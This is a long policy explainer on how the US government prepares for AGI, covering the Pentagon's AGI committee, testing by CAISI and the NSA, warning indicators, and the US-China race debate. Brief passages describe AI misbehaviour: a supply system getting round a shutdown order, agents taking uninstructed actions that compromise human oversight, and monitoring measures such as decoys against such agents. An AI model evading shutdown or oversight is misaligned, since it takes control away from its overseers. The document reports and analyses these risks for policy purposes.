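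The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Congress named 11 other members, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the Pentagon's chief financial officer and its chief AI officer. These people can change budgets and buying rules. But Congress did not name the under secretary for policy, who advises the secretary on strategy and war plans. The secretary can add that office and would have good reason to, because AGI would raise questions about deterrence as well as technology.

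### Has the committee met?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues reported that, as of 30 June, no public material showed whether he had done so or whether the committee had met. No later announcement has settled the question. The lack of public information is weak evidence of inaction, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to report either event. A task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computer systems on which staff can experiment safely, had the same 1 April deadline, but its leaders had to brief Congress by 1 August.

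Even a committee formed on time would have had no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates, who could satisfy Congress with a report that avoids the difficult disagreements. They also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so the format isn't hopeless. The committee can continue until the end of 2027, but Congress gave it nothing specific to deliver after the report.

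Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give it a more definite agenda. In a letter to Hegseth on 3 March, which appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He also suggested questions for the committee, including:

- How large is the gap between US and Chinese AI, in the performance of models and in total training compute?
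- Could AI become so good at AI research that one side gains a lasting lead?
- How might China sabotage or "poison" the development of US models?
- How well could the United States detect AI development in a secret Chinese data centre?

Banks wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be rapid or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for several possibilities. He could therefore ask these questions without predicting when AGI would arrive. They are also easier to answer than a request to analyse AGI in general, since intelligence analysts can at least estimate a country's computing power.

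The White House's new Super Intelligence Force may end up doing some of the committee's work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has a seat on the committee by law. He is also one of the force's leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If the force's 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October, its report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the committee's. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, so outsiders should soon be able to judge how much planning the Pentagon has done.

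### RAND's five problems

The five problems Jim Mitre described to the Senate are a useful test of any such plan. They are hard to solve together because a measure that helps with one can worsen another. In the table, the cyber strike and the malware are Mitre's examples, and the rest is illustrative.

| Problem | Example | A measure that would help | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden "wonder weapon" | A cyber strike disables an enemy's means of striking back | Build the capability first, in secret | A rival that suspects the programme may attack early |
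| A shift in the balance of power | Large numbers of cheap AI-guided drones overwhelm a few expensive ships | Put AI into every unit quickly | A faulty or disobedient model can reach more weapons and networks |
| Dangerous weapons for non-experts | A small group gets step-by-step help with virulent malware | Restrict the best models to approved users | Fewer soldiers and companies learn to use them |
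| AI that acts on its own | A supply system gets round a shutdown order to finish its task | Test each model at length before using it | A less cautious rival adopts the same technology sooner |
| Instability | Two governments each think the other is about to build AGI and prepare to attack its data centres | Tell the rival what the project can and can't do | The rival learns where it is behind and what to steal |

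People who care most about wonder weapons will want speed and secrecy, while those who care most about accidental war will want neither. Knowing when AGI will arrive can't settle that disagreement, though an early arrival would leave less time to find a compromise.

Section 1535 covers some of these problems reasonably well. It requires the committee to study threats from adversaries' AI, effects on commanders, and ways to override a system. The committee would study how AI could help terrorists or criminals only if its members chose to count them as adversaries. The section does not explicitly require the committee to ask how China might react to a US programme, which is the main question for anyone worried about instability. Banks came closer when he asked how Chinese officials think about the opportunities and risks of AGI.

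### The push for wider use

Hegseth has been much clearer in choosing speed over caution. In the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues quote him. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was accepting a greater risk of unintended behavior in order to adopt AI sooner.

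The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes Pentagon plans to turn intelligence about foreign military equipment into weapons much faster, and to give the whole department access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Both plans depend mainly on models that companies already sell or will sell soon.

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, which writes text and code. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that up to two million people a week were using it, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform came out (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). But the Pentagon has made using the platform mandatory (Collins 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*), so the number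 of users doesn't show how useful they find it. Someone who uses it to tidy up one email a week may also count the same as someone who uses it to plan a supply operation.

A task force run by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, both fairly junior officers, sends technical experts to military units to help them use the platform. The task force has produced more public evidence of activity than the AGI committee, whose members include some of the most senior officers in the country.

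The Pentagon is also putting commercial AI on its classified networks, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with several companies to do so. In July the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter that lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, lists seven, without Oracle, and reports that Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The stated aims were to bring data together and help people make decisions in combat.

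The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the terms of use for its models, so the company's absence is weak evidence of how soon officials expect AGI. The absence would still be a serious gap in a plan for AGI, since METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It matters less for ordinary military work, which other companies' models can do.

In June, President Trump tried to speed up the purchase of AI models. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to review their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". This is a kind of preparation for AGI. If a US company builds AGI and is willing to sell it, a department that can install a new model in weeks will be much better placed than one that needs a year. But the Pentagon also needs a plan for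 the cases in which a Chinese laboratory builds AGI first, or the US company finds that it can't control what it has built.

The largest sum that might relate to AGI is the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). If the Pentagon spent all of it in one year, that would be about 0.14% of US output, more than half the Manhattan Project's average yearly share. Such infrastructure could train very large models, but a department with two million weekly users also needs a lot of computing power just to run existing ones.

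Congress has not approved the money. The request is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans planned to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so Republicans have little time left to pass the package on their own.

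### The fiscal 2027 defence bills

The fiscal 2027 NDAA gives Congress its next chance to change the committee or add to its work. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its main AI provisions come from a subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. They would create a programme for reporting AI failures and security flaws, help the Pentagon install new models faster, and update the department's policy on autonomous weapons. None of the text's section summaries mentions AGI.

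The Senate Armed Services Committee also focused on systems that are available now or will be soon. Its bill would have the Pentagon deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) "at scale and speed" and write security standards for them. It would also put the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The AI section of the bill's summary does not mention AGI either.

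Outside groups and individual legislators have asked for more. In March, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military assess China's progress towards AGI. The Senate committee voted to extend the report until January 2032, but its summary of that decision doesn't mention such an assessment.

In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyber attack, persuasion and self-improvement. The Pentagon would also have to define several tiers of AGI, which would let officials plan for one level of ability at a time.

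Harrigan's amendment reads like a plan for a crisis, whereas Section 1535 mostly asks for studies. Officials would have to:

- run war games on how AGI could cause an emergency or upset existing war plans;
- write response plans that name the companies and data-centre operators to call;
- revise the military's contingency plans within a year to take account of the findings;
- assess the value of a single, highly secure AGI project run by the Pentagon.

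The last item would revive the idea of a government project, but only as a study. Harrigan also asked for ways to reduce the dangers of AI competition itself, a request that is not in Section 1535. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. The AGI committee has no such requirement and no staff.

In another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Valerie Foushee, a Democrat also from North Carolina, asked the Pentagon to review catastrophic risks from its own use of advanced AI. It is unclear whether the House adopted either amendment, and negotiators could still remove a provision from the House bill, as they did with the AGI committee's original name the year before. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiations were still going on in late November.

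### Does planning for AGI get in the way?

Many people who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster see AGI as a distraction. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction in 2025. Their best argument is Mitre's point from military history that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Adopting AI now also gives the Pentagon things that any future system would need, such as suitable networks and operators who know how AI fails. If AGI is 20 years away, a detailed plan written in 2026 will be out of date by the time anyone needs it, but better logistics will help in the meantime.

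The opposing argument is that the Pentagon's normal pace only makes sense if AGI is far away. Section 1533 of the 2026 law, for example, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Lifland and his colleagues think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, the Pentagon could finish its first round of assessments after that has happened.

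Section 1533 could also miss the most important systems. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The definition would cover a chatbot that helps 600 clerks with travel claims but not a model that helps 40 officers plan cyber attacks.

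The AGI committee's schedule is also slow by the same standard. Its estimate of the funding needed is due at the end of January 2027, about when the president normally sends Congress the fiscal 2028 budget, so it is very unlikely to affect a budget before fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.

The claim that planning for AGI is a distraction is much stronger against a crash programme than against a committee. A Pentagon project to build AGI would compete with GenAI.mil for chips, engineers and money. But if the committee's 13 named members met four times a year for two hours, they would spend about 100 hours a year between them, plus whatever time their staff spent preparing. That is very little for a department requesting more than a trillion dollars, even if AGI turns out to be decades away.

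Faster buying and careful testing are hard to reconcile. People who expect AGI soon want the Pentagon to be able to use new models quickly, but many of them also think those models will be the most dangerous to install without thorough tests. Trump's June memorandum offers a sensible partial answer for autonomous weapons by having the policy reviewed every year as AI changes. The Pentagon could do the same for its testing rules without agreeing on a date for AGI. It would still have to decide who can delay a model that fails a test when commanders want it immediately, and Hegseth's strategy suggests the commanders would usually get their way.

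## How would the government know that AGI was near?

US officials would probably first hear about AGI from the company that built it, and they would struggle to check the claim. The government tests some frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent and mainly for dangers such as hacking. The best early sign of AGI would be AI doing most of a company's own research, which only the company can see directly.

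### Why outsiders find it hard to tell

CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up (CNAS 2025). A company can also use a model internally for months before selling it, so the products that officials can buy may be well behind the best AI.

Published tests are a poor substitute for inside knowledge. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which one is better or how fast they are improving. METR's time-horizon tasks already have a version of this problem. Models can also learn the answers to a widely shared test during training, which raises their scores without making them more capable.

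Testers can avoid the second problem by keeping their questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, so the test can still measure improvement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, launched a broader testing platform in July that also relies on data developers can't get elsewhere. Neither is a test for AGI, and a model could do very well at chemistry and still be poor at running a research project.

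Foreign progress is even harder to observe, because an estimate of a country's computing power doesn't show how good its models are. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 forum had to rely on public information when they judged that AGI played a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has rehearsed this problem with people playing the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company asked for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. A simulated national security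 adviser led the discussion, and the players had to recommend a response to the president.

The exercise is part of a larger series. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry taking part. The runs total more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run.

Players in Two Moonshots often wanted to help US companies with investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about what was holding the companies back, so they couldn't be sure that any of these measures would speed up the work.

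The players divided most sharply over China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those more worried about safety were willing to trade some of the US advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The risks players found acceptable also depended on how much they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large gain wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

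They lacked the information to settle several of these arguments, including whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the US company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They also disagreed about how much time remained to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

The two claims call for different kinds of evidence. A Chinese plan to build AGI in a year could be genuine and still fail, and the $200 billion involved is little more than a quarter of what four US companies planned to invest in 2026. Officials could test the US company's claim immediately if the company let them use the model. They would have good reason to test it, since a company seeking public support benefits from calling its model AGI.

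RAND's exercise is useful mainly as a list of questions that officials would want answered within hours. Nobody could answer most of them today. Six runs of a game can't predict what a real cabinet would do, and its designers made verification important by putting two unproven claims into the scenario.

### The warning signs proposed in 2025

The Federation of American Scientists forum on 18 September 2025 tried to identify warning signs before such a crisis. Speakers thought that scores on exams such as the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, were a poor measure of danger. They wanted to watch for AI that could automate a substantial part of research, work alone for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military and strategic decisions. The Federation suggested pairing each threshold with signs that officials could observe.

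Participants also wanted the government to watch for an increase in activity related to biological weapons, which might show that AI was helping people who previously lacked the skills. This would be a late warning, and such activity can increase for other reasons.

Oliver Stephenson's background paper for the participants describes a more graded scale from Google DeepMind. On this scale, AI is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" above that. An official could use it to assess a model's level on different tasks without deciding whether the model was AGI.

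The forum's thresholds are sensible, but they lack numbers. One official might take a "substantial" part of research to mean 30%, and another 80%. Speakers also expected the abilities to emerge unevenly, so the signs may not all appear at the same time.

Stephenson's paper shows why numerical estimates are useful. It put the best models' time horizon at just over two hours in 2025 and its doubling time at seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have been about four hours in spring 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours then. METR had revised its tasks in between, but a gap that large should still have prompted officials to reconsider their plans.

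### What testers can see now

CAISI has the government's best direct view of unreleased models. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

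The centre itself is struggling. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report from November 2026, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", has also stopped publishing its findings.

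Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Officials may still be receiving good test results in private, but outsiders can no longer check whether they are.

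The NSA is responsible for a separate screening process. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities, and put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. Developers can decline to share a model early but can't opt out of the NSA's tests (Breaking Defense, 2026). If a developer didn't cooperate, the NSA would presumably learn less about its model, and later.

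The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests' metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the document in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

This screening could easily miss AGI. A model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be "covered". The 30 days also count back from a planned release to outside partners, so a company that kept its best research model for its own staff would have no date to count from, although it could choose to consult officials during development.

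The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September adds outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without measuring how close it is to AGI. The accord also covers companies' internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and executives promised to meet regularly to agree on best practices, according to NDTV.

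### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body whose remit could cover this problem is Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which started the 120-day period for producing its report. The report is due on about 12 February 2027, 12 days after the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee's report is due.

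The charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements that agencies could make under existing law. The White House can extend the force's work or hand it to an agency.

At the first meeting, members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The advisers could cover automated AI research under the third subject, but it isn't listed separately. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, argued in 2025 that one model would not improve itself and pull far ahead. He may be right, but his view makes the report less likely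 to include a section on detecting such self-improvement.

The force also plans to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It discussed no new laws or rules. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, has said officials won't simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves. According to MeriTalk, he suggested to CNBC that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify their findings.

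One day after the first meeting, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices follow a recommendation in the 2025 AI Action Plan, so the agencies were working on them well before the force existed.

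NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued voluntary practices for "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The Hugging Face hack would very probably qualify. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of the precautions: restricting each agent's network access, planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't, and preserving the model's weights for investigators. The agencies also ask operators to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA.

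These reports would be valuable for safety but an unreliable sign of AGI. The number of incidents reported could rise because agents were becoming more capable, because companies were monitoring them better, or because one company had become careless. An AGI that did as it was told would cause no control incidents.

By November the White House was citing the force and the commissioned report when journalists asked about CAISI's troubles. Clayton has said he expects dialogue with industry to produce mechanisms.

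### Which indicators should change policy?

Officials could decide in advance which evidence would make them act. Fist and colleagues, for example, think any future effort to slow AI development should begin by specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The responses in this table are illustrative.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Who controls the data | Possible response |
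|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Sample research tasks and record who led them and how often people stepped in | The developers | Test the models that companies use internally |
| Sustained acceleration | Compare the rate of improvement over several successive periods | The developers, for unreleased models | Reconsider chip sales and military buying schedules |
| Theft of model weights | Check access logs and outgoing data; compare suspicious foreign models | Developers, their cloud providers and intelligence agencies | Tighten security and limit the thief's access to chips |

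The first indicator depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, runs half of its experiments and makes 5% of the decisions about what to study. The company could truthfully call its research mostly automated or barely automated. The share of decisions matters most for an intelligence explosion, because human judgement will limit the pace as long as people make nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings.

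Acceleration is closer to what planners need to know, because it measures the result of automation. But a single estimate can't show whether progress will keep accelerating. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but the confidence interval reached 2.8. If METR estimated 2.5 next spring, officials could not be confident that the pace had risen again. They would need more precise estimates or several more of them.

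A much higher threshold would be easier to recognise. According to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about "AIR-10", an automated researcher that compresses ten years of AI progress into one. But by the time anyone confirmed a tenfold speedup, the government might have only weeks to respond. A company could also reach the threshold without anything visible happening that day.

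A smaller change could alter some decisions. In the invented chip example, tight controls were better if the chance of AGI within six years was above one third. An official who put that chance at 20% might reasonably raise the estimate above one third after two or three readings that each showed faster progress than the last.

The theft of a model's weights would show that a US lead in models may have disappeared, but not that AGI is near. The weights of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. Copying them at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, and the company might notice. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take nearly 12 days but be easier to hide in ordinary traffic. The government might learn of it only if the company detected it and chose to tell someone, or if spies found the copy abroad.

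### Can officials rely on companies' figures?

The main objection to this is that officials would base decisions about war, trade and public money on figures from companies with a stake in the outcome. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

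A company that wants investment or government help may exaggerate its progress toward AGI, like the company in Two Moonshots, while one that fears regulation may understate it. Other companies will have noticed the June order against Anthropic. Participants in the 2025 forum had already recommended secure channels through which companies could report worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive consequences.

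An invented example shows how much independent testing could help. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain company has built AGI. The company would announce it 90% of the time if it had, and 30% of the time if it had not. After an announcement, the probability that the company has AGI is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

A test for AGI is far more useful if developers haven't seen the questions. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a system is AGI, and an independent test passes 90% of AGIs and only 5% of systems that fall short. A pass would raise the probability to about 86%. But if the developer had trained its model on the test questions, so that half of the inadequate systems passed, a pass would raise it to only about 38%.

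Some remedies would need no new law. CAISI's agreements already allow for classified testing, so its staff could ask to read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. The auditors promised in the accord could check how each company calculates the share of its research that is automated, so that the figures could at least be compared across companies.

CAISI would need more people to do such work. Matching its British counterpart's budget would cost about $70 million more a year, or 1.4% of the sum announced for the Genesis Mission. Even then, it could examine a company's internal models only if the company agreed or Congress required access.

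## Is the United States in a race with China to build AGI?

US and Chinese companies are competing to build the best AI, and some in each country say they want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that China's government is trying to build AGI first, and the US government doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race either. The idea of a race still affects policy. In September 2026, officials used it to justify rejecting a slowdown that the heads of four leading AI developers had supported.

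*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. US policy fits this definition when officials oppose regulation or restrict chip exports, but not when they approve the sale of Nvidia H200 chips to China.

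### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. His argument makes four claims:

- AGI is near. Aschenbrenner thought it could plausibly arrive by 2027, with superintelligence soon after.
- Superintelligence will give whoever controls it a decisive economic and military advantage.
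- China is a serious contender.
- Being first is safer than slowing down, because the leader can use part of its lead to make AI safe.

He concluded that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Removing any one of these claims makes the case for hurrying much weaker.

AI companies have made similar arguments. In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic told Congress that the United States could win the race to "powerful AI", which he thought developers could build by late 2026 or early 2027. He wanted stronger chip controls and more government testing, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025).

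Officials usually argue for leadership in AI in general. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the country must not lose, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian article in Népszava that cites Politico. A country can want the best military AI, as it wants the best aircraft engines, without believing that the contest will end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line. If no level of AI lets one country dominate the others, a country that falls behind can still catch up.

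### Would AGI give one country decisive power?

The case for racing is much stronger if AGI is near, because a lead of several months today is unlikely to matter if AGI arrives in 2050.

Even if AGI comes soon, the country that builds it first may not be able to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, the size of the lead matters more than who reaches any particular level first.

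Estimates of the US lead range from three to 18 months. In September 2026, Trump put it at a year or more, perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators in May that it was six to 12 months and had recently grown (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that openly available Chinese models are three to six months behind, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Both countries have models that outsiders can't test, so any of these figures could be too high or too low.

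Like Mitre, the second Cipher Brief article stresses adoption, and it calls such a lead militarily meaningless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends partly on making many weapons, and that robotics has progressed fairly slowly. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Spies might also steal the leader's advances.

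Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of months into a lead of many levels of capability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces than gorillas are at guessing how people could defeat them. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including the prediction that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest.

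### What does China want?

China's national plans focus on AI leadership and widespread use. The 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither plan gives a date for AGI. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that China wanted to replace the United States as the world's leading AI power by 2030. China could do that by making the most widely used models, without building AGI.

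Chinese leaders have shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render the phrase as "AGI", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. The heads of Chinese companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called AGI the company's destination, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

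Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). His claim is compatible with Wu's speech, because a company can want to build superintelligence without its government seeking to dominate the world.

Rendall and colleagues also see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. DeepSeek, for instance, publishes its methods. But a secret state programme would leave few public traces, so openness among companies can't rule one out. The public evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but it doesn't show a national race to AGI.

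The companies that talk about a race often have something to gain from it. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the country in its contest with China. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. Some people who warn about China are surely sincere, though.

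### Is it safer to be first?

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously and used it as an argument for racing. He wrote that with a "healthy lead", the United States could "cash in" part of that lead for safety work. If the country were 12 months ahead, it could stop for six months to make a model safe and still be first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

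Rendall and colleagues doubt that this plan would work. China might attack before the United States had a superintelligence, and the United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its rules. A US monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. Above all, the government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

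They think a race could end badly in three ways: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. Two of the three authors also wrote the earlier paper against racing, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could increase the risk of nuclear war. Fast autonomous weapons could attack the systems leaders use to command their forces. AI could help one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, which would give the threatened country a reason to fire early in a crisis. Leaders who rely on AI advice might also leave themselves less time to think or call the other side. Some of these dangers require only that a government *believe* its rival could destroy its weapons.

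Part of the argument that a race raises the risk of losing control of AI is that researchers would have less time to study each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful if a company that finds a problem feels unable to stop.

People who favour racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and may soon use them as assistants, so slowing AI down could slow safety research as well. But even if that research made AGI do what its developers intend, it wouldn't stop a government from misusing the AGI, or a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent that. Treaties and laws address those dangers, and better models wouldn't speed up the work of legislators as much as they could speed up safety research.

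Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against the idea that removing rules on AI makes a country safer. Abiri points out how quickly leads disappear, and argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty and that poorly controlled AI can give enemies tools for propaganda and biological weapons. These arguments are convincing for inexpensive rules such as incident reporting. But a rule that delayed every US frontier model by six months would erase the entire US lead, by Michael's lower estimate, unless China accepted a similar delay.

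### How talk of a race could start one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Higher numbers represent better outcomes, but only their order matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

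The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

To reflect the dangers of a race, the paper lowers the score for both countries racing from 2 to 1. That alone doesn't change the best choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 for losing to China. The best choice would change only if both countries racing were worse than losing to China, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise but leave aside.

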